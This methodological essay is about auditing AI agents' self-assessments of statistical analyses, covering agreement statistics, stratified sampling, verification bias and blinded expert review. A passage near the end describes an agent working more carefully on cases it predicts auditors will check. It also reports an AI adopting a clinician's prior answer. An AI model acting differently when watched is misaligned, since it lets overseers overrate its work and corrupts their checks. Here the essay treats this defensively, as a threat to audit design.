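In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 four contested questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. For each question, 20 agents had instructions stating one prior belief and 20 had instructions stating the opposing one. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models to the same data and chose one to report, which produced 160 analyses. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report different conclusions, and Miao and colleagues wanted to know whether bad methods were the reason.

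GPT-5.4, a different company's model, reviewed each analysis after another agent had repaired faulty statistical inference. It had to fail any analysis with a methodological error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160, or 86%, and three separate runs gave nearly the same pass rate.

Miao and colleagues then compared this reviewer's judgments with those of human experts. They drew 40 analyses at random, ten per question and split evenly between the two beliefs. Three reviewers with PhD-level statistical training judged each one by the same criterion, without knowing which belief the analyst held or that the analyst was an AI. The human reviewers and the model both worked from a structured summary of each analysis, so neither could have caught a bug in the code.

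A majority of the human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 analyses (78%). The AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40 (70%), for an AC1 of 0.52. The average AC1 between pairs of human reviewers was 0.30. Miao and colleagues call the AI's agreement moderate. They chose AC1 over kappa because most analyses had passed and they were worried about the prevalence paradox.

Only one table of counts fits these figures:

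| | Majority failed it | Majority passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI passed** | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| **AI failed** | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| **Total** | 9 | 31 | 40 |

The reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 analyses (70%). A reviewer that passed every analysis would have agreed on 31 (78%), with an AC1 of 0.72. The real reviewer's kappa is about 0.20. The prevalence paradox, in which kappa is low despite high agreement, doesn't explain this figure, because 70% is not high when passing everything would score 78%.

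If the majority was right, the AI reviewer caught four of nine faulty analyses (44%). The 95% Wilson interval runs from 19% to 73%, so the sample gives only a very rough estimate of how well the reviewer finds errors. Of the 29 analyses it passed, the majority thought five were faulty (17%, with an interval from 8% to 35%). The AI also failed a larger share of these 40 analyses than of the full 160, by more than chance would usually produce, so the sample may not be typical.

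The AI's score of 0.52 and the human reviewers' 0.30 aren't directly comparable, so they don't establish that the AI agrees with people better than people agree with each other. The AI's verdict was compared with the majority verdict of three reviewers, which smooths out some individual mistakes, while each human's verdict was compared with another individual's. A fairer test would compare the AI with one reviewer at a time. Agreement between the reviewers was also low, which makes their majority verdict a shaky standard for judging the AI. An AC1 of 0.30 with an average pass rate of 69% means that two reviewers agreed about 60% of the time, for a kappa of only about 0.06.

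None of this undermines the paper's main argument that agents can reach opposing conclusions by defensible methods. That argument depends more on people having passed most of the analyses on both sides. But the check gives little reason to trust the AI reviewer's verdict on any particular analysis.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) studied whether chatbots abandon their positions under philosophical pressure. Two human annotators labelled the same 30 responses and also agreed 70% of the time, but their kappa was 0.40, twice that of the AI reviewer above. Au and Noronha had picked responses so that both outcomes were well represented, which made agreement by chance much less likely. A 70% agreement rate can therefore be clearly better than chance in one study and worse than the rate from approving everything in another.

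### Expert "consensus" on 92% of questions

Some studies report consensus among several experts instead of agreement between two raters, and consensus can be even easier to reach. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (Kokkas, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts and four AI models assessed 24 papers on whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer. Three experts from a group of seven answered each question that needed specialist knowledge, without seeing the models' answers. They reached consensus on 310 of 336 multiple-choice answers (92%), but Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was only 0.34.

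Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the answers among the cases. An alpha of 0.34 means that the experts disagreed about two-thirds as much as shuffled answers would. For two raters giving pass or fail verdicts, alpha is usually close to kappa, and in the worked example it is also 0.54.

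The gap between 92% and 0.34 comes largely from the definition of consensus. Kokkas and colleagues counted a consensus whenever at least two of the three experts gave the same answer, which always happens on a yes/no question. If three people guess at random, at least two will match 78% of the time with three options and 62.5% of the time with four. If each person has an 80% chance of picking a particular one of four options regardless of the paper, the figure is 93%.

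Kokkas and colleagues thought alpha was the misleading number because, with only three raters, a single different answer changes it a lot, so they designed their own measures. They have a point, since all three experts gave the same answer to most of the questions, and only four of the 336 sets of answers contained a direct contradiction, such as one expert finding that the evidence supported the virus's role and another that it refuted it. Alpha also suffers from the prevalence paradox, so a dominant answer would lower it. The full distribution of answers would show how much of the disagreement matters, which neither summary number can do.

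The study also shows that a model can agree with experts on most questions about a paper and still miss nearly all of its known faults. Adding GPT-5's answers to the experts' did not lower overall agreement, and it raised agreement on multiple-choice questions. But GPT-5, working from the full texts, found only one of the 13 contradictions that a human evaluator had found in the papers. It found 12 of the 13 when it was given just the relevant passages. (It also found five that the evaluator had missed, so the 13 were not a complete list.)

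### What to report instead

The most useful thing an auditor can publish is a table of four counts: the wrong and sound analyses among those the agent passed, and the same among those it flagged. Readers can use it to compute the agreement rate, kappa or AC1, and to see how a self-assessment that passed every analysis would have scored.

The missed-error rate and the catch rate should appear beside the table. Each needs its own interval because they are calculated from different numbers of cases.

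Suppose experts review a random sample of 200 analyses from the worked example, and the sample happens to match the whole batch exactly. They find 9 wrong and 171 sound analyses among those that passed, and 12 wrong and 8 sound among those flagged. The 95% Wilson intervals are:

| | Count | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 183 of 200 | 91.5% | 87% to 95% |
| Missed-error rate | 9 of 180 | 5% | 3% to 9% |
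| Catch rate | 12 of 21 | 57% | 37% to 76% |

The agreement rate has a fairly narrow interval because it is calculated from all 200 reviews. The catch rate is calculated from only the 21 wrong analyses, so after 600 working days of expert review the auditor still can't tell whether the self-review catches well under half of the errors or three-quarters of them.

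## Which cases should the experts be given?

Even 200 randomly chosen reviews give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, so an auditor might try to get a better one by giving the experts only certain kinds of cases, such as analyses that passed or analyses on which two self-reviews disagree. That choice determines which rates the auditor can estimate.

| Cases the experts read | What the auditor can estimate |
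|---|---|
| Simple random sample of everything | All five rates, though the catch rate only roughly |
| Passed cases only | The missed-error rate |
| Flagged cases only | The share of flags that are correct (60% in the example) |
| Disagreements between two reviewers only | How often each reviewer is right when they disagree |
| Hand-picked cases | No rate |
| Passed and flagged cases, sampled separately | All five rates, after weighting |

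Hand-picked cases can prove that a kind of error exists, which helps developers fix it. But they can't show how common the error is, because whoever picked them may have favored cases that were strange, short or in a familiar field.

Checking flagged cases is a good way to find false alarms. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) tested three AI financial analysis agents, using a program to check each number the agents reported against company filings. The researchers first looked at a sample of one agent's failed claims and found that 172 of the 224 failures were the program's mistakes. After they fixed the program, the share of that agent's numbers that referred to the right company, period and quantity rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the agent's answers had not changed. But a sample of failed claims could not reveal wrong claims that the program had passed.

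### Verification bias

Doctors have the same problem with screening tests. They usually send patients for a definitive test only if the screening result is abnormal, so they rarely learn about the illnesses that screening missed. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if cancer is as common in the patients without biopsies as in those with biopsies in the same scan group, about 67 patients with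 abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer. The scan then detects only 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

This is the Begg–Greenes correction, which uses the proportions among checked cases to fill in the unchecked ones, separately for each test result. It also lowers the false-alarm rate from 42% to 9%. The scan misses many cancers but raises few false alarms, the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggested.

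An audit of passed cases avoids this bias if it reports only the missed-error rate, since the catch rate also depends on the flagged cases. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* adds that rates within one verdict stay unbiased only if the verdict alone determined which cases were checked. If experts pick the passed analyses that look suspicious, the missed-error rate will be wrong, probably too high.

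The correction is also fragile when the experts find few missed errors. In Cronin and Vickers's example, one missed cancer among the 40 biopsies would give a corrected catch rate of 87%, and two would give 77%. They also cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected catch rate of 100%, which one missed case would have lowered to 70%.

A subtler bias arises when flagged cases get a better check than passed ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this makes a test look better on both kinds of mistake. Suppose senior experts examine the flagged analyses in the worked example, while juniors skim the passed ones and notice only half the errors. The missed-error rate would appear to be 2.5% instead of 5%, and the catch rate 73% instead of 57%.

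### Reading only the disagreements

Experts can find errors efficiently by reading the analyses on which two self-reviews disagree, because one of the reviews must be wrong. If the two equally accurate self-reviews from the first section make mistakes independently, they disagree on about 256 of the 2,000 analyses, and experts who read all 256 find about 103 errors. But the disagreements give no direct evidence of how many wrong analyses passed both reviews.

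If the two reviewers make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the experts get no cases to read. Few disagreements can therefore mean either that the reviewers are good or that they make similar mistakes.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents stop an industrial analysis once a check shows that the data can't support it. Three language models and a panel of experts judged the same 60 decisions. The models were unanimous on 34, but about one in eight of those verdicts differed from the experts' majority. Peng and colleagues conclude that sending experts only the cases where the models disagreed would halve the experts' reading and work for triage, but not for estimating a rate.

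Medical researchers call a version of this practice discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one, then use a third test to settle only the disagreements. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says the practice is generally not recommended because its estimates are biased. The US Food and Drug Administration singled it out for special attention in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*.

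Giving the senior expert only the cases where a junior reviewer disagreed with the self-review biases the agreement rate upward. Suppose the junior reviewer agrees with the self-review on 85 of 100 cases, and the senior expert rereads the other 15. The agreement rate rises each time the expert sides with the self-review, and it can't fall because nobody rereads the 85. Even deciding each of the 15 cases by coin toss would raise the rate to about 92%. The auditor can fix this by also giving the expert a random sample of the 85 and weighting the results from the two groups by group size.

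### Sampling passed and flagged cases separately

In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the cases into groups called strata and draws a random sample from each. The agent's verdicts naturally divide the cases into two strata, the analyses it passed and the analyses it flagged. For example, the experts might read 80 passed analyses and find 4 wrong, and read 20 flagged analyses and find 12 wrong.

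The sample contains 16 errors in 100 analyses, but this overstates the overall error rate because flagged analyses make up 20% of the sample and only 10% of the whole. The auditor has to weight each stratum by its actual size. Each passed analysis in the sample represents 1,800 / 80 = 22.5 analyses, and each flagged one represents 200 / 20 = 10. The estimated number of errors is 4 × 22.5 + 12 × 10 = 210, or 10.5% of 2,000.

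| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 16% | 10.5% |
| Missed-error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 75% | 57% |
| False-alarm rate | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| Agreement rate | 88% | 91.5% |

The weighted figures match the full table of 2,000 because this sample happens to be perfectly typical. The missed-error rate is the only one that needs no weighting, since it concerns a single stratum.

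The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the truth. For a stratified estimate of the true error rate, it is

√( W₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

where W is a stratum's share of all cases, p is its error rate and n is the number of cases the experts read from it. For 80 passed and 20 flagged analyses, this is √(0.9² × 0.05 × 0.95/80 + 0.1² × 0.6 × 0.4/20), or 2.45 percentage points. A simple random sample of 100 has a standard error of 3.07 points, and would need about 156 cases to match the stratified one.

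Stratifying helps because it removes one source of luck. A simple random sample might include 5 flagged analyses or 15, and since 60% of flagged analyses are wrong, this shifts the estimate a lot. (An auditor who has already drawn a simple random sample can weight it afterwards by the known totals of 1,800 and 200, which lowers the standard error to about 2.6 points.)

The 80/20 split comes from Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. Under this rule, each stratum's share of the sample should be proportional to its size times its standard deviation, which for right-or-wrong verdicts is √(p(1 − p)). The passed stratum holds 90% of the cases, but they are mostly alike, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The flagged stratum holds the other 10%, which are more mixed, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The products are 0.9 × 0.22 ≈ 0.20 and 0.1 × 0.49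 ≈ 0.05, a ratio of about four to one.

The exact split matters little. A proportional split of 90 and 10 gives a standard error of 2.58 points, and a split of 70 and 30 gives 2.51. An even split gives 2.86, which is still lower than the standard error of a simple random sample.

### Other aims need other splits

The 80/20 split is best for the true error rate. It is also best for the agreement rate, because the verdicts vary equally within each stratum. An auditor with 100 reviews and a different aim should divide them differently:

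| Aim | Best split (passed / flagged) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 80 / 20 | 2.5 points |
| Missed-error rate | 100 / 0 | 2.2 points |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0 / 100 | 4.9 points |
| Catch rate | 84 / 16 | 12.7 points |
| Difference in error rate between flagged and passed cases | 31 / 69 | 7.1 points |

The last aim is useful for testing whether the verdicts carry any information. Even with the best split, the catch rate remains very uncertain because it depends on missed errors, and the experts expect to find only about four of those among 84 passed analyses.

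Finer strata can help with that if something other than the verdict separates risky passed cases from safe ones. Suppose the agent was unsure about 300 of the 1,800 passed analyses, and those 300 contain 60 of the 90 missed errors. Reading 36 of the unsure cases and 64 of the others estimates the missed-error rate with a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 2.2 for a single random sample of 100 passed analyses. The random sample would need about 141 cases to match that.

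Sorting cases by the agent's confidence can work even if that confidence is inaccurate. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out that random sampling within strata and correct weights make the estimate valid, and that confidence is used only to sort the cases. They found that language models' stated confidence was often far too high but still useful for sorting.

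Their experiments also show how stratifying can make the estimate less accurate. They simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, checking 200 answers each time. Dividing the checks equally among the confidence groups gave a typical error of 4.56 points, compared with 2.46 for a proportional split and 2.41 for Neyman allocation. A simple random sample would have given about 2.8. The equal split did worse because most answers fell into a few large groups, and it used too many checks on the small ones.

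An auditor who has no verdict or confidence score to sample by can use the type of task instead. In *EVOCOWORK*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people review a sample of the paper's office tasks, stratified by difficulty and source. Stratifying this way ensures that some tasks of every kind are reviewed, but it improves precision only if error rates differ between strata.

Neyman allocation requires error rates that the audit is supposed to measure. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) substitutes a guess from a smaller model, which answers each question ten times. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses automatic scores instead and finds that the benefit depends on the set of cases and the automatic judge.

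Another option is a small pilot audit, but it can mislead. If the pilot draws ten passed analyses from the worked example, there is about a 60% chance that all ten will be sound. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula assigns no further reviews to the stratum, which contains 90 errors. *TS-Neyman* avoids this by continuing to sample strata whose spread is still uncertain. A simpler precaution is to give every stratum at least its proportional share unless there is good evidence for giving it less.

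### NumTrace: how weighting turns 64% into 88%

After fixing their program, Zhu and colleagues froze it and drew a new sample of 420 items. For each of the three agents, they took 60 claims that had passed every check, 60 that had failed at least one, and 20 questions that the agent had left unanswered. A financial analyst saw labels from two language models, then judged every item against the original filings.

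One of the checks, called binding, tests whether a number refers to what the agent says it does. In one failure, an agent reported that an investment group held 256 shares of a company. That figure was in the filings, but it counted only the shares held by one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

The expert found that 229 of the 360 sampled claims (64%) passed the binding check. But half of the sampled claims came from the failing stratum, which contained only about 13% of all the claims. When the sample is weighted to represent all the claims, the expert's pass rate is 88.0%, with a 95% interval from 83.2% to 91.6%. The program's pass rate in the same weighted sample is 90.6%. Its actual rate across all 4,369 claims was about 90.8%, so the weights evidently worked well.

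The two pass rates are close partly because mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out. After weighting, about 5% of the claims that the program passed on binding were wrong, and about 20% of those it failed were right. Comparing only the overall pass rates would have shown a gap of 2.6 points, although the expert and the program disagreed on about 6% of the claims.

Taking equal numbers of passing and failing claims made the estimate of the overall pass rate less precise. Its interval is about as wide as a simple random sample of 230 claims would have given. But the expert saw far more failing claims than a random sample would have contained, which made it possible to estimate how often the program wrongly fails a claim.

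### Many statements from few reports

One report contains many statements, so experts often check individual statements instead of whole analyses. Statements from the same report tend to be right or wrong together, since they share data, code and assumptions. A hundred statements from ten reports therefore contain less information than a hundred from separate reports.

The *design effect* measures the loss. With m statements from each report, it is

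1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the within-report correlation, which is 0 if statements from the same report are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are all right or all wrong together. If 10% of all statements are wrong and ρ is 0.2, finding one wrong statement raises the chance that another in the same report is wrong from 10% to 28%.

With ten statements from each of ten reports and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent reviews that would give the same precision, is 100 / 2.8, or about 36. If the experts judged all 100 statements sound, the upper bound on the error rate would be roughly 8% instead of 3%.

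Having experts check more statements from the same ten reports soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed 10 / 0.2 = 50. Spreading the 100 statements over 50 reports, two from each, raises the effective sample size to 83.

But every new report takes time to understand. A standard formula from survey research gives the best number of statements per report as

√( (cost of opening a report / cost of checking a statement) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

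If an expert needs eight hours to understand a report and half an hour for each statement, the answer is eight statements per report.

NumTrace shows how much clustering can matter. Its hardest questions asked for the combined holdings of a group of investment managers, and only nine groups were usable. One agent passed the binding check on 48.5% of its 103 claims about these groups. Treating the claims as independent gives an interval from about 39% to 58%. When Zhu and colleagues resampled whole groups instead, the interval ran from 29% to 68%.

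### DMAIC-Bench: 60 audited decisions

Peng and colleagues had experts audit 60 decisions without seeing the automatic scorer's verdicts. In 40 of these, a check had failed and the agent should have stopped or changed course. The scorer counted any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent left the result out of its report, whereas the experts judged whether the report relied on the invalid evidence.

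These 40 came from 566 such decisions by 11 agents. Peng and colleagues divided the 566 into five groups by the kind of check that had failed. They sampled roughly in proportion to each group's size, with at least five from each, and stratified by the scorer's verdict within each group. Each sampled decision represented between 9 and 16 of the 566.

The experts found that 18 of the 40 reports (45%) relied on invalid evidence. Weighting raised this only to 47%, with an interval from 31% to 61%. The change was much smaller than in NumTrace because the strata had similar sampling rates. In the other 20 decisions, the agent should have continued. The report claimed too much in 30% of these, but Peng and colleagues did not weight them, so this figure describes only the sample.

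To limit clustering, the sample included at most one decision per run and seven per agent. Two agents still accounted for 10 of the 18 bad reports. Leaving out any one agent would put the estimate between 40% and 51%, so the main finding does not depend on a single agent.

The estimate applies only to decisions that could have been sampled. Two of the 13 agents in the wider study finished too late to be included. One stratum contained a single decision, which the experts had already seen in an earlier study, so the weights cover 565 decisions instead of 566. Omitting one decision has a negligible effect, but a pipeline that loses its longest or messiest analyses before sampling could leave out many of its errors.

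### How to draw the sample

The draw should be random because all of these formulas require a known chance of selection for each case. The auditor should number the cases in each stratum and use a random-number generator to select from them. The experts should not swap a difficult case for an easier one.

The auditor should also record the list of cases, the strata, the random number generator's starting value (its seed) and every case drawn. Without a record, someone could keep drawing samples until one looks good. In the worked example, someone who draws three samples of 30 passed analyses and reports the best one has a 52% chance of reporting no errors, compared with 21% for a single sample. Peng and colleagues published their seed and fixed their protocol before the review.

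The record should include cases that the experts could not resolve. Suppose they draw 100 analyses that passed the agent's self-assessment, find errors in 3, and give up on 10 that are too hard to check. Dropping the 10 gives an error rate of 3.3%. Counting them all as sound gives 3%, and counting them all as wrong gives 13%. Reporting that range is more honest because errors may well be more common in work that is hard to check.

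The sample should be drawn after the agent's self-review is final. If the agent can still revise its verdicts, cases can move between strata, which makes the sampling weights incorrect. Developers might also fix problems in the sampled cases and leave the same problems in the rest. Zhu and colleagues note this limitation in their own work because they had debugged their program on one agent's answers, so its results for that agent are not a fully independent test.

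Finally, the agent must not be able to tell in advance which cases the experts will read. If it can, it may work more carefully on those cases, and the audit will overstate the quality of the rest. Publishing the seed too early would create this problem, because an agent with the seed and the list of cases could compute the draw. The auditor can instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed at the start and reveal the seed once the verdicts are final. This prevents the agent from using the seed and lets anyone confirm that the auditor did not change it.

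## How far can the experts' own verdicts be trusted?

The calculations so far assume that experts judge every case correctly and independently of the agent. But experts can make mistakes on their own, and those who read the agent's verdict first may adopt it.

When experts adopt the self-review's verdict, the self-review looks better on every measure. Suppose experts see the self-review of all 2,000 analyses in the worked example, adopt its verdict 40% of the time, and otherwise judge correctly. They report only 54 of the 90 missed errors and accept 32 of the 80 false alarms as real errors. The missed-error rate then appears to be 3% instead of 5%, the catch rate 74% instead of 57%, and the agreement rate almost 95% instead of 91.5%. The resulting table of counts would not reveal the problem.

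### Blinded review in AutoMat

In a blinded review, the expert reaches a verdict before seeing the agent's. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, used this method to check an AI judge. Their benchmark, AutoMat, asks coding agents to reproduce 85 claims from materials science papers. The judge scores each attempt from 1 (failed) to 5 (fully reproduced), and a 4 or 5 counts as a success.

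Experts scored 40 of the runs on the same scale. The sample covered different agents and types of task. The experts had the task materials, the record of what the agent did and the files it produced, but not the agent's final answer, its self-evaluation or the judge's score.

| Expert's score | Judge gave 1 | Judge gave 2 | Judge gave 3 | Judge gave 4 | Judge gave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
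| **2** | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 5 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The judge's and experts' scores were identical in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%). Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.69. Eight of the nine disagreements were by two points, and the judge's score was lower in seven of those. After talking to the experts, Huang and colleagues concluded that materials scientists give more credit for partial success because they know how hard these calculations are to reproduce.

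Most of these disagreements don't affect whether a run counts as a success. The expert and the judge agree on that in 38 of the 40 runs, and the judge never passed a run that the expert failed. But the judge passed only 13 runs, so even with no errors among them, the upper bound on the missed-error rate is 21%.

The check covered a separate AI judge, so it doesn't establish how reliable the agents' self-evaluations were. But the experts had seen neither the judge's assessments nor the self-evaluations, so the same 40 expert scores could be used to test both. Blinding lets an auditor reuse the experts' verdicts to check a new judge or a revised self-review without paying for the reviews again.

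In AutoMat, a single expert judged each run, and that expert had written the study the agent was trying to reproduce. Authors know details of the method that nobody else does, but they may also be unusually generous or strict about their own work. Blinding can't fix this weakness, and without a second expert, there is no way to tell how much of the disagreement came from the judge.

Blinding can also fail because the expert infers the agent's verdict. The record of a run may contain remarks such as "all checks passed", which the auditor should remove if the expert doesn't need them. An expert who knows that the sample contains only passed analyses also knows the agent's verdict on each one. To prevent this, the auditor can mix in some flagged analyses, in random order, without telling the experts how many there are.

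### What happens when reviewers see the AI's answer

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which parts of an AI's output mislead people. Online workers checked the accuracy of sentences written by a chatbot. An AI fact-checker had already examined the same sentences, and different groups of workers saw different parts of its output. The comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence in its verdict was low.

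When the fact-checker was right, workers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate, compared with 71% for workers who had no help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than workers without help. Workers who saw only the search results and quoted evidence were 79% accurate when the fact-checker was right, and did no worse than workers without help when it was wrong (64% against 62%). A verdict shown with neither reasoning nor a confidence score also helped when it was right, and did no statistically clear harm when it was wrong. The clear harm came from wrong verdicts shown with reasoning or a confidence score. This is a problem for anyone who shows experts a full self-review, because a self-review usually includes an argument.

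By a later round the workers had become much better at the task, but showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence still lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. People corrected 82% of the typos, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules to correct. Errors in scientific analyses are more likely to be of the second kind. Everyone saw a suggested answer, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors people would have found without one.

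In a study by Beck and colleagues, some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the other participants and missed more errors, though they also raised fewer false alarms. Many review forms similarly ask experts for an explanation only when they disagree with the agent. A fairer form would ask for about as much writing whether the expert agrees or disagrees. Beck and colleagues also found that people with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, while a bonus for accuracy made no real difference.

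The evidence closest to scientific review comes from Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper and look for errors in its code. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT freely. In the rest, ChatGPT led the work, and the researchers could not read the paper or the code themselves.

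| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Teams with an AI assistant found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the paper's claims) as teams without one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Chance could easily explain the difference in minor errors.

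This experiment tested the effect of AI assistance, not of seeing an AI's verdict, because ChatGPT had not graded the papers beforehand. Over-reliance may not explain the gap, since the assisted teams that used ChatGPT less did not find more errors. If anything they found fewer, though the groups were too small to be sure. The experiment used models from 2024, which are far weaker than today's, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. It still shows that experts with AI help can reproduce results just as often as experts without it while missing more of the errors that matter.

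Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). An auditor who has to show experts the agent's verdict could include the track record of its self-review, but hiding the verdict is a stronger protection.

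Some evaluators have shown reviewers the AI's verdict anyway and said so. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compares an AI judge with human labels and acknowledges that the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, "which anchors toward it". The agreement rate from such a check is best treated as an upper estimate.

### Judging first and reconciling afterwards

The best argument for showing experts the self-review is that it may contain criticisms they would miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated criticisms that AI and the papers' human reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. No human reviewer had raised about 26% of the AI's criticisms, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. An expert who doesn't see such criticisms will probably pass some faulty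 analyses.

Showing the verdict might also save time, which matters when a review takes three days. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), checking an AI's proposals triggers anchoring, but hiding them leaves the expert "completely unsupported".

A compromise is to have experts record a verdict before they see the self-review, then let them reconsider. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried this with 70 clinicians and a customised GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Some clinicians diagnosed each case before seeing the AI's analysis. After they saw it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12, so clinicians sometimes gave up a better answer when they reconsidered.

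Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did even better on those two parts, by 8.9 percentage points. They took about 10.5 minutes per case, compared with 11.5 for those who answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital that wants the best diagnosis might therefore show the AI's analysis first. But an auditor needs the expert's verdict to be independent of the agent's, because otherwise it isn't useful as a check.

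The clinician's answer also influenced the AI. When the AI saw that answer first, its supposedly independent analysis included all of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. If an auditor asks an agent to respond to an expert's criticism, the agent may simply agree. The auditor should therefore save the self-review before the agent sees anything the expert has written.

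The auditor should publish the agreement rates from both before and after reconciliation. If experts reconsider only the cases on which they disagreed with the agent, agreement can only go up, as in discrepant resolution. It also helps to require a checkable reason for each changed verdict, such as a line of code or a recalculated figure. "The agent's argument was convincing" is not enough, since blinding is meant to keep experts from being swayed by convincing arguments for wrong answers.

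### How often experts disagree

Experts can be wrong even when they are blinded. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms.

| Question | Criticisms rated twice | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 |
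| Does it have enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 |

The two scientists in Kim and colleagues' study mostly disagreed about which criticisms were incorrect. The published figures imply that each scientist rejected about 11% of the criticisms, and that when one rejected a criticism, the other did so only about 36% of the time. Kim and colleagues call the agreement on correctness "almost perfect", based on Gwet's AC1 of 0.82, but most of that agreement was on criticisms that both scientists accepted.

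We can't calculate the scientists' accuracy from these figures on how often two of them agreed. Suppose all the scientists were equally reliable and made mistakes independently. If 5% of the criticisms were incorrect, the figures fit scientists who spotted about 84% of the incorrect ones and wrongly rejected 7% of the good ones. If 20% were incorrect, the figures fit equally well with scientists who spotted only 44% of the incorrect ones and wrongly rejected 3% of the good ones.

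Experts disagree more when a question calls for judgement. In the cancer study by Kokkas and colleagues, all three experts gave different answers to 7.7% of the multiple-choice questions and 19.8% of the rating-scale questions. The three-way disagreements on multiple-choice questions were all about sample adequacy, applicability to African populations, or criteria for whether a microbe causes cancer. An auditor can reduce such disagreement by asking narrower questions, such as whether the code does what the report claims, instead of whether the analysis is "sound".

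### Correcting for the experts' mistakes

If the auditor knows how often experts make each kind of mistake, a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 can correct the error rate estimated from their verdicts. Rogan and Gladen designed it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a share p of the cases is wrong. Experts find a share s of the wrong cases, and they also reject a share r of the sound ones by mistake. The error rate they report is, on average,

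reported rate = s × p + r × (1 − p).

The first term is the real errors they find and the second is the sound cases they reject. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (reported rate − r) / (s − r).

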